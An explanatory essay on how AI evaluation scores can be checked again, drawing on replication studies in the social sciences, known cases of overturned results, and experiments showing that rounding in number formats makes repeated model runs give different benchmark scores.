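# Reproducibility and Independent Recomputation as Standards for Trusting AI Evaluation Results

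## What can be checked again in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a test that measures what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Usually someone gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, marks each answer right or wrong, and reports the share of right answers as a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and companies and governments use them to decide which model to buy or which risks to prepare for. Most people who rely on these scores see only the score and sometimes a description of how it was produced, not the test or the model's answers.

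Other sciences have the same difficulty with published results, and they usually address it by having someone repeat part of the work, but people disagree about which part. One outsider may add up the same marks again while another writes a new test, and both may say that they "reproduced" the result, although they checked very different things. NIST, the US standards institute, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026.

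### How a score comes about

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its new model answered 172 of 200 science questions correctly, or 86%. Producing that figure took several steps, and someone made a choice at each one.

The first component is the set of test items, in this case 200 questions with known answers. Each question comes with a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do and in what form to answer. People write prompts differently, even for multiple-choice tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs such tests independently, compares four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. All four use the same questions and answer options, but their instructions and default temperatures differ. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each next word, and the default is 0 in one implementation,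 0.5 in two and 1.0 in another. Even the two implementations from OpenAI don't match each other.

If the task takes many steps, such as repairing a fault in a program, the model also needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it instructions and tools and lets it act repeatedly. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifts scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

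Most evaluators reach a model through an endpoint, an online service that a company runs. Two companies can serve the same open model with different results. Epoch AI found some endpoints that cut answers short and others that returned empty ones. In one case, Amazon's service did not receive the setting for how hard the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who reported "high reasoning effort" in that case would unknowingly be reporting a setting that had not been applied.

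A grader marks the model's output. The grader may be a few lines of code that look for a letter from A to D, a suite of software tests, a person, or a second language model with a marking scheme. For multi-step tasks, the record to save is the full transcript, which contains every message, tool call and tool result in order, and the final answer.

Finally, someone turns the marks into one number. With a single attempt per question this is plain addition, but evaluators often make several attempts, and the score then depends on how they combine them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times out of three and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three. The same marks can therefore be reported as 42%, 75% or 98%, depending on what the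 evaluator wants to measure. Evaluators also differ in what they average over. According to the forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores for o3-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks, averaged over 4 trials, while Google averaged Gemini 3's over 10 trials, apparently on the full set.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, divides the steps of an AI evaluation into generating outputs (prompt format, model settings) and evaluating them (scoring criteria, graders). Generating outputs again means calling the model again, but re-evaluating the existing outputs requires only the evaluation record, which is everything the evaluator saved: items, prompts, settings, model version, outputs, marks and scoring code.

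### Five checks, from a recount to a new test

*Recomputation* means calculating the reported score again from the saved outputs and marks, without calling the model. For example, an outsider counts the items marked correct in the developer's file and finds 170 out of 200, a score of 85%. The developer's count was higher because its script had counted two of the correct items twice.

Recomputation catches this sort of mistake. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, list coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping as reasons why a published figure may not be reproducible. They also distinguish two ways of checking a figure. In "push button" reproduction, the checker runs the original authors' code on the original data with little further effort. Where the authors shared only data, the checker writes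 new code from the description in the paper. Had the outsider in the example run the developer's script, it would have counted the same two items twice and printed 172 again.

A recount takes every mark as given, though. If the grader accepted wrong answers, the recount adds them up correctly.

*Re-grading* means marking the saved outputs again, with the same grader or another one. A second grader checks the 200 answers and agrees with all 30 rejections, but also rejects 4 of the 170 answers that the original grader accepted. That leaves 166 accepted answers and lowers the score from 85% to 83%.

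Graders can also err in the other direction, and by much more. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks contained randomness that made an exact match impossible. After fixes, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Re-grading could account for only part of that increase, because the new scaffold also changed the model's outputs. The same article describes a case from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR found tasks that told agents to reach a stated score but had graders that required a higher one, so models lost marks for following the instructions.

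Re-grading saved answers with the same grader is a weak check when the grader is a fixed rule, because the rule will return the same marks. It is more useful when the grader is a language model, which can mark the same answer differently the second time. In either case, re-grading doesn't show whether the evaluated model would give the same answers again, or whether the saved answers came from that model.

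In a *re-run*, an evaluator gives the same test to the same model and collects new outputs. In the example, the evaluator keeps the original grader. Of the 170 items the model got right before, it now gets 8 wrong, and it gets 6 right that it had missed. The new total is 168, or 84%. The total changed by only two, but 14 items, or 7% of the test, were marked differently. The new total should be compared with 170, because comparing it with the published 172 would attribute a gap of four items to the model when two of them came from the counting error.

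Some change between runs is normal, and NAAIMES warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how the provider batches requests. A re-run can therefore show how much of a score was luck, and it can expose a developer that published the best of several runs. It can also show that the reported settings did not produce the score, or that the model behind the endpoint has changed. But a re-run repeats every fault in the test itself. If the grader is too lenient, the two scores can agree closely and both be too high. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) illustrates this with arrows clustered in the outer ring of a target, which are precise but inaccurate.

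In an *independent reimplementation*, a second team takes the 200 questions and the written description of the test, then writes its own prompt, its own code for querying the model and its own grader. If it gets a score of 164, or 82%, that probably doesn't contradict the original result. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got averages between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of one implementation varied over a similar range. A score of 120, however, would point to a bug in one of the two programs, or to some detail that affects the score but is missing from the description.

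How much a mismatch means depends on the type of test. Epoch AI says that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond match those of independent runs, so a large gap there would be suspicious. On a test with a scaffold, two competent teams can differ by ten points or more without either having made a mistake. Both teams are also still using the same 200 questions, so if the answer key has errors or the model saw the questions in training, the problem affects both results.

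*Replication* means testing the same claim with new items or an independently built test. For example, someone might write new questions of the same kind, keep the developer's prompt and grader, and find that the model gets 78% right. This check comes closest to telling most readers what they want to know, which is how good the model is at this kind of question, beyond the original 200.

A failed replication doesn't show what went wrong. The original questions may have been in the model's training data, in which case, as NAAIMES notes, it can score higher on them than on unseen data. The new questions may be harder than their author intended. And if the new set also has 200 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of seven points. Telling these causes apart takes further work, whereas the recount led straight to the line of code that counted two items twice. Even a successful replication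 doesn't show that multiple-choice questions are a good measure of scientific ability, because the new questions share any weakness of the format.

A result can pass a wide check without passing the narrower ones. If a developer has deleted all the model's outputs, nobody can recompute its 86% score, but a test with new questions might still support it. Conversely, if a model had memorised the test, its marks will add up to the same total every time, even though it might score lower on new questions.

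### Three vocabularies for the same checks

Other authors mostly call these checks "reproducibility" and "replicability", but they don't agree on which word means which. The National Academies cite a review by Lorena Barba that sorted the usage into three groups. The first makes no distinction between the words. The second uses "reproducibility" for regenerating a result from the original data and code, and "replicability" for reaching the same finding with new data. The third swaps these definitions.

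The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society whose journals and conferences award badges to papers that pass such checks, has belonged to two of the camps. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that it was swapping its two terms to agree with other fields. A "results replicated" badge from 2019 therefore certifies what a "results reproduced" badge certifies today, so readers have to check the version number. Under the current definitions, "reproduced" means that a different team got the same result with the same setup, "using the author's own artifacts" (such as data and code), while "replicated" means that a different team got it with artifacts it developed "completely independently".

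The National Academies define reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with "the same input data; computational steps, methods, and code; and conditions of analysis". They define replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data.

The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) sets out the finer terms needed by SCORE, a large US-funded programme that checked published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. Testing reproducibility means asking the same question with the same data and the same analysis. Testing robustness means asking the same question with the same data but other justifiable analyses. Testing replicability means asking the same question with independent data. The Center adds that a successful reproduction does not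 by itself imply a successful replication.

Robustness is easy to overlook in AI evaluation. Suppose 5 of the 30 answers marked wrong in the example were blank because a server failed. Counting them as wrong gives 170 of 200, or 85%. Leaving them out gives 170 of 195, or 87%. Both methods are defensible, but the model beats a rival that scored 86% only if the blank answers are left out.

The definitions from the National Academies and SCORE turn on the word "data", and it isn't obvious what the data are when the subject is a language model. If they are the model's outputs, a re-run collects new data and counts as a replication. If they are the 200 questions, and the model is just one more program that processes them, the same re-run is a reproduction. I.e. two careful people can apply one definition to one experiment and choose opposite words. With the outputs as the data, the terms line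 up roughly like this:

| Check | ACM badge since 2020 | National Academies | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Reproduced | Reproducibility | Reproducibility |
| Re-grading, same grader | Reproduced | Reproducibility | Reproducibility |
| Re-grading, another grader | No exact term | No exact term | Robustness |
| Re-run | Reproduced, if the model is unchanged | Replicability | Replicability |
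| Independent reimplementation | Closest to replicated, though the questions are the author's | Replicability | Replicability |
| Replication | Replicated, if the new team also builds its own code | Replicability | Replicability |

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier studies of commercial models and adopted ACM's definitions. They concluded that their work fitted neither term, because the models had changed and the shared materials were imperfect, and they used the two words interchangeably. They were honest about the poor fit, but readers still have to work out what they repeated. "We recounted the saved marks" or "we ran the same questions again in June" would be clearer than either word.

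### What "independent" means

The vocabularies also differ on who may do the checking. ACM requires a different team for both of its badges. The National Academies accept a replication by the same investigators in the same laboratory, so a replication in their sense need not be independent.

"Independent" itself bundles together three conditions: a different team, different code, and no stake in the result. They often come apart.

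An outsider with no stake in the result who runs the developer's script still gets 172, because the error is in the script. A colleague of the developer who writes new code to do the count gets the correct figure, 170. For catching a counting bug, writing new code therefore matters more than having someone outside the organization do the check.

The CORE-Bench corrections came from the company whose model gained 53 points from them. The rounding fault was real, and anyone can confirm it by reading the grader. But a developer has an obvious reason to look for graders that reject right answers, and much less reason to look for graders that accept wrong ones, like the 4 in the example. If nobody looks for wrongly accepted answers, the final score can be too high even when every repair is correct.

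An outside team that uses its own code may also have an interest in the results, or a sponsor that does. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers, paid for the credits that Epoch AI used in its experiments on OpenRouter's platform. Epoch AI disclosed this and said that it kept full editorial control, and its findings included faults that appeared when requests went through OpenRouter. The sponsorship is a reason to read the method closely, but it is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

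The value of a different team is clearest in a reimplementation. People who built a test know what they meant by "standard prompt" and will fill in missing details from memory, often without noticing. A team that has only the written description can't do that, so it will soon find out whether the description is enough to run the test.

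## What the replication crises in science showed

The best-known early attempt to measure how often published findings replicate came from psychology. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Despite the title, these were replications with new participants, not recalculations from the original data. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Only 36% of the replications found one, and the effects were on average about half as large. Some psychologists objected that several replications had departed too far from the originals to count against them. The project also covered only psychology, so it could not show whether psychology was worse than other fields.

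It probably wasn't. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports that SCORE, a much larger project, found similar success rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. The definitions of reproducibility, robustness and replicability given above come from SCORE.

### What SCORE found

SCORE began in 2019 and published its main results in *Nature* in April 2026. The Center for Open Science counts 865 collaborators and 3,900 evaluated claims. The three central studies, one each on reproducibility, robustness and replicability, drew on social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018.

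For the reproducibility study, Miske and colleagues randomly sampled 600 papers from 62 journals. They looked for each paper's data in the paper itself and online, and wrote to the author if they found nothing. They got the data for 24% of the papers, and both data and code for 20%. For some of the rest, they could find the source data, such as a public census, and try to rebuild the dataset from the paper's description.

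They assessed 143 papers and reproduced 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. "Precisely" means that every statistic behind a claim matched the published one, including the sample size, effect size and p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect). "Approximately" means that the figures were within 15% of the published ones and the p-value was off by no more than 0.05.

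The approximate standard is fairly lenient. Suppose a paper reports an effect of 0.40 with p = 0.03, and the analysts get 0.35 with p = 0.07. SCORE would count that claim as approximately reproduced, even though the new result misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold. When several teams had worked on the same claim, the project also chose between their results using rules it describes as maximally generous.

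Analysts reproduced far more papers when they had the original data and code. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a press release on the study, reports that with both, they precisely reproduced 77% of papers and at least approximately reproduced 91%. When they had to rebuild the dataset, they precisely reproduced about 11%. With the original data but no code, they precisely reproduced 43%, according to the accepted manuscript, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones.

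*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports the same pattern within one journal. In the project, 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. They fully reproduced 58.2% when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The teams often had less trouble with the final calculation than with working out the earlier steps, such as which participants the original researchers had excluded and how they had constructed their variables.

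Miske and colleagues warn that a failure to reproduce a result does not prove that the paper is wrong. The analyst may have made a mistake, or the paper may have reported correct figures but described the analysis incompletely. The team also notes that the overall success rate depends on how one counts papers without data. The rate was 72% for the papers they could assess, but outsiders could confirm 17.5% of the whole sample of 600. The 72% may be closer to the share of papers that report their results accurately.

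A paper's conclusion can depend on the choice of analysis even when its figures are reported correctly. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens. For one claim from each of 100 studies, at least five independent analysts received the original data. They chose their own methods for testing the claim, and other researchers judged whether those methods were appropriate.

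Only 34% of these reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original result in Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. With a tolerance four times as wide, the share rose to 57%. The conclusions held up better, with 74% of reanalyses agreeing with the original, 24% finding no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% finding the opposite. So the direction of a finding was much more dependable than its size. That matters for AI evaluation, where a claim that one model beats another can rest on a gap of two or three points.

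In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers. They designed most of the tests with enough data to detect the original effect almost every time if it was real, and had other researchers review the plans in advance. They found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original for 151 claims, or 55%. When each paper counted equally, the figure was 49%. For about 10% of the papers, they found a significant effect with an opposing pattern.

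The effects were also much smaller in the replications. The median correlation, a measure of how closely two things vary together, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Tyner and colleagues expected some decline, because they had selected only positive results, and a study that happens to overestimate an effect is more likely to report a positive result. The success rate is also uncertain, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 published criteria they applied. The highest rate came from pooling the original evidence with the new evidence, which counts the original result as evidence for its own replication. Anyone who repeats an AI evaluation can also choose among criteria, and should say what will count as agreement before seeing the new score.

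According to the Center for Open Science, the results of the three kinds of check were only modestly correlated. A reader who knows that a paper's figures add up therefore learns fairly little about whether its finding will replicate in new data.

### Two results that outsiders overturned

Percentages like these don't show what an error looks like or how someone comes to find it. Two well-known cases do.

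*Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that since the Second World War, advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year, while less indebted ones had grown. Politicians in several countries cited the paper to argue for public spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the figures for a class assignment but couldn't do so from public data. He asked Reinhart and Rogoff for help, and they sent him their working spreadsheet.

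*Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013), by Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, reported that one formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. That mistake alone lowered the average for the high-debt group by about 0.3 percentage points.

The rest of the gap came from choices about which data to include and how to weight them. The calculation left out some early postwar years for three countries and gave every country the same weight, however many years it had spent above the 90% line. Britain had 19 such years, with average growth of 2.4%. New Zealand had only one left after the exclusions, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and that year counted as much as Britain's 19. With all the data included and each year of each country counted once, average growth in the high-debt group was 2.2%.

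Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong but defended their weighting and denied choosing the years to suit their result. Equal weighting is a choice an economist can defend, so the dispute over it is about robustness rather than arithmetic. The working spreadsheet, with its formulas intact, revealed both the formula error and the weighting. A printed table of averages would not have shown the five missing rows or the weight given to New Zealand.

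The other case did more direct harm. In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported in *Nature Medicine* that patterns of gene activity could predict which chemotherapy drug would work for a patient. They had derived the patterns by comparing laboratory-grown cancer cells that were sensitive to a given drug with cells that were resistant to it. Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked two biostatisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to work out how it was done.

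Baggerly and Coombes had public measurements of the laboratory cells and the Duke team's posted files, which listed genes and labelled cells as sensitive or resistant. When they ran the analysis themselves, their gene lists matched some of the published ones only after they shifted every entry by one row, so those published lists named the genes next to the right ones. For some drugs, the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were reversed, so the method would have recommended a drug to the patients least likely to benefit from it. Some samples appeared more than once, and a few of these duplicates had contradictory labels.

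When Baggerly and Coombes set out their criticisms in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (2009), Duke was already using the predictions to assign patients to treatments in clinical trials. Duke suspended the trials that autumn but restarted them a few months later, after a review by outside experts who had not received Baggerly and Coombes's latest criticisms. It stopped the trials again in mid-2010, when a newsletter revealed that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Journals then retracted the papers, and in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had included false data in his research.

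Baggerly and Coombes needed the gene lists, the labels and the original measurements to find the problems, because each revealed errors in the others. They could show that the errors existed without knowing whether anyone had made them on purpose. But their recalculation, though correct, was not enough to stop the trials for good, because the people with the power to stop them also had to receive it and act on it.

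### Machine learning's own record

Machine learning has its own typical error, called leakage. Researchers normally train a model on one part of their data and test it on another. Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during training, so the test score overstates how well the model will do on new cases.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields, a figure that Research Information's *Nine ways a paper tells you it won’t reproduce* repeats. These are known cases, gathered from reviews by people who were looking for such problems, so the count is not an error rate.

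They also examined civil war prediction in detail. They could check the 12 papers that had complete code and data available, and four of these contained leakage. Those were the only four of the 12 that claimed a large advantage for complex machine learning models over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one of them, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. They said nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

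Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to estimate how reproducible machine learning research is as a whole. They selected 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and tried to reproduce the 22 for which they could get the necessary materials. They spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact its authors. They reproduced six papers fully and five partly, or half of the 22. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers that shared both code and data, and 33% of those that shared only data.

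A failure in that study doesn't necessarily count against the paper, because the team often ran out of time or computing power. Gundersen and colleagues cite an earlier project in which Edward Raff wrote new code for 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5% of them. His success rate rose to 84% when he contacted the authors. Gundersen and colleagues also found that poorly documented data was associated with failure but poorly documented code was not, and that even messy or incomplete code was much more useful than none.

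A much larger study, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), builds on those two percentages, 86% and 33%. It used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for mentions of seven things that help an outsider repeat the work, including open code, open data and hardware details. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

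The study also reports that reproducibility rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. These figures are easy to misread, because Coakley and colleagues did not re-run anything. They multiplied the share of papers with code and data by 86%, multiplied the share with data only by 33%, and added the results. For 2024 that is 64% × 0.86 + 27% × 0.33, or about 64%. (It is a coincidence that the answer equals the share of papers with code and data.)

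The calculation rests on very few cases, since the 86% is six papers out of seven and the 33% is five out of fifteen. A standard 95% confidence interval for six out of seven runs from about 49% to 97%. The method also assumes that rates from a few papers published in 2012, 2014 and 2016 apply to every conference and every year up to 2024, although the experiments have changed a great deal. It counts a paper that reproduced only partly as reproducible, and it counts a paper as having open code if it mentions a link, whether or not the link works. Coakley and colleagues say that the estimate is inferred from documentation and highly uncertain. Their figures for what papers mention are much firmer and show a real change in habits.

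Formal rules don't obviously explain that change. Four of the five conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, starting with NeurIPS in 2019, and the fifth began to encourage an optional statement. Coakley and colleagues compared the trend for each of the seven items at each conference before and after these measures. Reporting improved faster afterwards in 15 of 35 cases, which is no better than chance. Hardware reporting was the exception. They also found no systematic difference between papers with and without industry authors, but they suggest that companies may now publish only the work they are happy to share. If so, the result is weak evidence of what companies disclose when they report scores for their products.

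Shared code also lets an outsider repeat an experiment, but doesn't show what happened when the original team ran it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI systems that carry out research tasks. Developers released code for 83% of the systems but execution traces or seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) for only 38%. With only the code, an outsider can start a new run but may get a different result, and needs the saved trace to see where the published figure came from.

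### The argument from science to AI evaluation

These cases suggest that errors in reported results are common and that people who report results gain from flattering ones. Readers need the saved evidence to find the errors, because the report doesn't show them. Evaluators should therefore save the evidence and let others examine it, and readers should be wary of a score that outsiders can't check. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, draws a similar conclusion for regulators, who need reliable research to assess what AI systems can do.

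It is hard to dispute that errors are common in the fields that people have checked. Even when SCORE's analysts had both data and code, they could not reproduce the results even approximately for about 9% of papers. Some of those failures will have been the analysts' own mistakes, but these papers came from researchers who had at least been willing to share their data and code. Baggerly and Coombes observed that the most common errors were simple ones, such as a shifted row. SCORE's percentages justify checking AI evaluations, but they describe social science papers from 2009 to 2018, and there is no reason to expect the same rates in AI evaluations.

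The evidence on incentives is less direct. Tyner and colleagues' project extracted every claim from a subset of SCORE papers, and about 90% of those claims were statistically significant. For 80% of papers, the replication found smaller effects than the original. Both findings fit a system that rewards positive results, but selection by journals can produce them even if every author is scrupulous. The civil-war papers are stronger evidence because their errors were exactly where the striking claims were.

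A company that reports its own model's score has at least as much reason to want a good result as an academic has. This probably leads more often to the uneven search for faults described earlier than to fraud. Whether the company wants a high or low score depends on the test. On a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, the company may prefer a low score, and a bug that makes the model fail will get less attention than one that makes it succeed.

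Reading a paper carefully helps a little. A reader can notice that it doesn't say which data were excluded, and can conclude that nobody will be able to check the result. But that shows only that the result is hard to verify, not that it is wrong. Reinhart and Rogoff's average looked normal on the page, and economists discussed it for three years before any outsider saw the formula behind it. A benchmark score gives a reader even less information, since 86% looks the same whether or not a script counted some items twice.

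The claim that saved evidence reveals errors needs the most qualification. The evidence has to include the step where the error occurred, and somebody has to check it. Brodeur and colleagues' teams did much worse without the final dataset, and Herndon needed formulas as well as numbers. Similarly, a file of marks from an AI evaluation is not enough to find a faulty grader. The saved evidence may also be false or selective. For example, a complete record of one run does not show that the developer deleted four worse runs.

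### Where the analogy breaks

In some ways an AI evaluation is easier to check than a psychology experiment. A psychologist saves a few measurements of a person, such as a reaction time and some answers on a scale, and the rest of what the person did is lost. When a model answers a written question, the evaluator can save the entire question and answer. The steps from the answer to the score are usually code, which the evaluator can save too. Outsiders should therefore rarely have to rebuild a dataset from a description, the task at which SCORE's analysts did so badly. The record is less complete when an agent acts on something outside the test, such as a live website, because the transcript shows what the site returned but not what it would have returned to a different request.

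An AI model may be harder to find again than participants for a psychology experiment. Tyner and colleagues note that no replication is exact, citing a 2009 study that used President Obama to test political attitudes. Someone repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama or the current president. But they can still recruit plenty of participants, and the original claim was about people in general. An AI evaluation score usually describes one particular model. If the company withdraws that model, nobody outside can run the test on it again, and testing its successor doesn't check the original score. The saved record is then the only remaining evidence, so deleting it does more damage than it would in psychology.

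Checks on AI evaluations also have to come sooner than checks on scientific papers to affect any decision. SCORE published its results between eight and seventeen years after the papers it examined, and Herndon and his colleagues took three years to correct a figure that still mattered to governments. Slow correction is acceptable in science because scientific claims are supposed to last. Buyers and regulators, however, often act on a model's score within weeks of its release, and three years later hardly anyone uses the model.

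Finally, SCORE's link between sharing and reproducibility is a correlation. Papers with shared data and code were reproduced far more often, but careful researchers may be more willing to share, and those who suspect a mistake in their files may keep them private. Miske and colleagues precisely reproduced about 70% of the papers from journals that required data sharing and 40% of those from journals with no such policy, but economics and political science journals were much more likely to have one, so the difference may partly reflect field. They called the evidence only suggestive and said a burdensome policy could even lower the success rate by leading researchers to share files that nobody else can use.

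We therefore can't promise that AI developers will report more accurate scores once they have to share their records. The prospect of an outside check may make them more careful, but SCORE didn't test that. Records are worth keeping even if accuracy doesn't improve, because they let outsiders check the scores. The authors' data were missing for three quarters of SCORE's sample, and in most of those cases the analysts couldn't recalculate anything, however accurate the papers may have been.

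## Controlled experiments on why a repeated run gives a different score

In the hypothetical re-run of the 200 science questions, 14 answers received a different mark. Some variation of this kind is deliberate. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. At a temperature above zero, the software picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, so two runs will normally differ.

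A model's answers to the same question differ between runs even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). Many evaluators have reported a single run because they expected an unchanged model to give the same answer every time. Since 2025, several teams have run controlled experiments to find out why the answers differ and how much the scores change as a result.

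### How rounding changes an answer

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and then 1000 + 8 = 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

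The same thing happens in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. But if the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and it does so again when 0.0027 is added. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing, both orders give the same total.

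A model performs billions of multiplications and additions for each token, and changing their order can slightly shift the final probabilities. These shifts usually don't affect greedy decoding, because the most probable token is well ahead of the others. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the shifts in four models on several NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The shifts were much larger for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 than for tokens that were almost certain or almost impossible, and their size was similar across models and chips. If that similarity holds more widely, some models have less stable scores because their top tokens are nearly tied more often or their answers are longer, not because their arithmetic is noisier.

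Yuan and colleagues show one such close call in two BF16 runs on the same question. The outputs matched until one token, where the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the second run chose "have" instead of "know" on a lead of 0.01 percentage points.

From then on, the model is continuing a different text in each run, because it calculates each token from all the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the texts diverge. They ran 350 requests one at a time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then repeated them alongside other requests, with every output fixed at 512 tokens. The two versions of an output often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it most pairs matched for almost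 no tokens before the next difference.

Changing one word of a model's output, such as "the" to "that", often leaves the final answer and its score the same, and in a short answer there is little later text for the change to affect. But a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers. At many points two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, and an early change can lead the model to try a different method or make a different mistake.

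### How far the scores move

To measure the effect on scores, Yuan and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models. They ran each model in 12 set-ups, varying the type of GPU (the chip that does the calculations) between two options, the number of GPUs between two and four, and the number of questions processed together between 8, 16 and 32. They kept the prompts the same and used greedy decoding throughout. They then repeated the runs in different number formats.

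The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 is a larger mathematics test.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
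| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The zeros are the strongest evidence that rounding is the cause. The FP32 runs used the same 12 set-ups but kept more digits in each number, and the differences in accuracy almost disappeared. The texts also became much more stable. On MATH500, the first model in the table gave diverging answers to 99.6% of the questions in BF16. In FP32, the share was 5.8% according to the paper's appendix and 2.2% according to its main text.

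The 9.15 figure is a standard deviation across 12 runs, so the gap between the best and worst runs was larger. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so those two runs must have differed by at least six problems, or 20 points. But deciding each problem by a coin toss would also give a standard deviation of about 9.1 points. The model's score is therefore about as unstable as scores on a test of this length normally get, and 12 runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

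Rounding can make a single run on a very short test almost useless, but it changes the score on a longer test much less. Yuan and colleagues caution that they did not run large-scale experiments on models with more than 70 billion parameters.

They also varied GPU type, GPU count and batch size separately to see which mattered most, but found no clear pattern in accuracy. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, later isolated the effect of the number of GPUs. When several GPUs share a layer of a model, each adds up its own part of a sum before they combine the parts, so the number of GPUs determines how the additions are grouped. Running Qwen3-8B on one, two, four or eight GPUs changed its AIME'24 accuracy by more than 4%.

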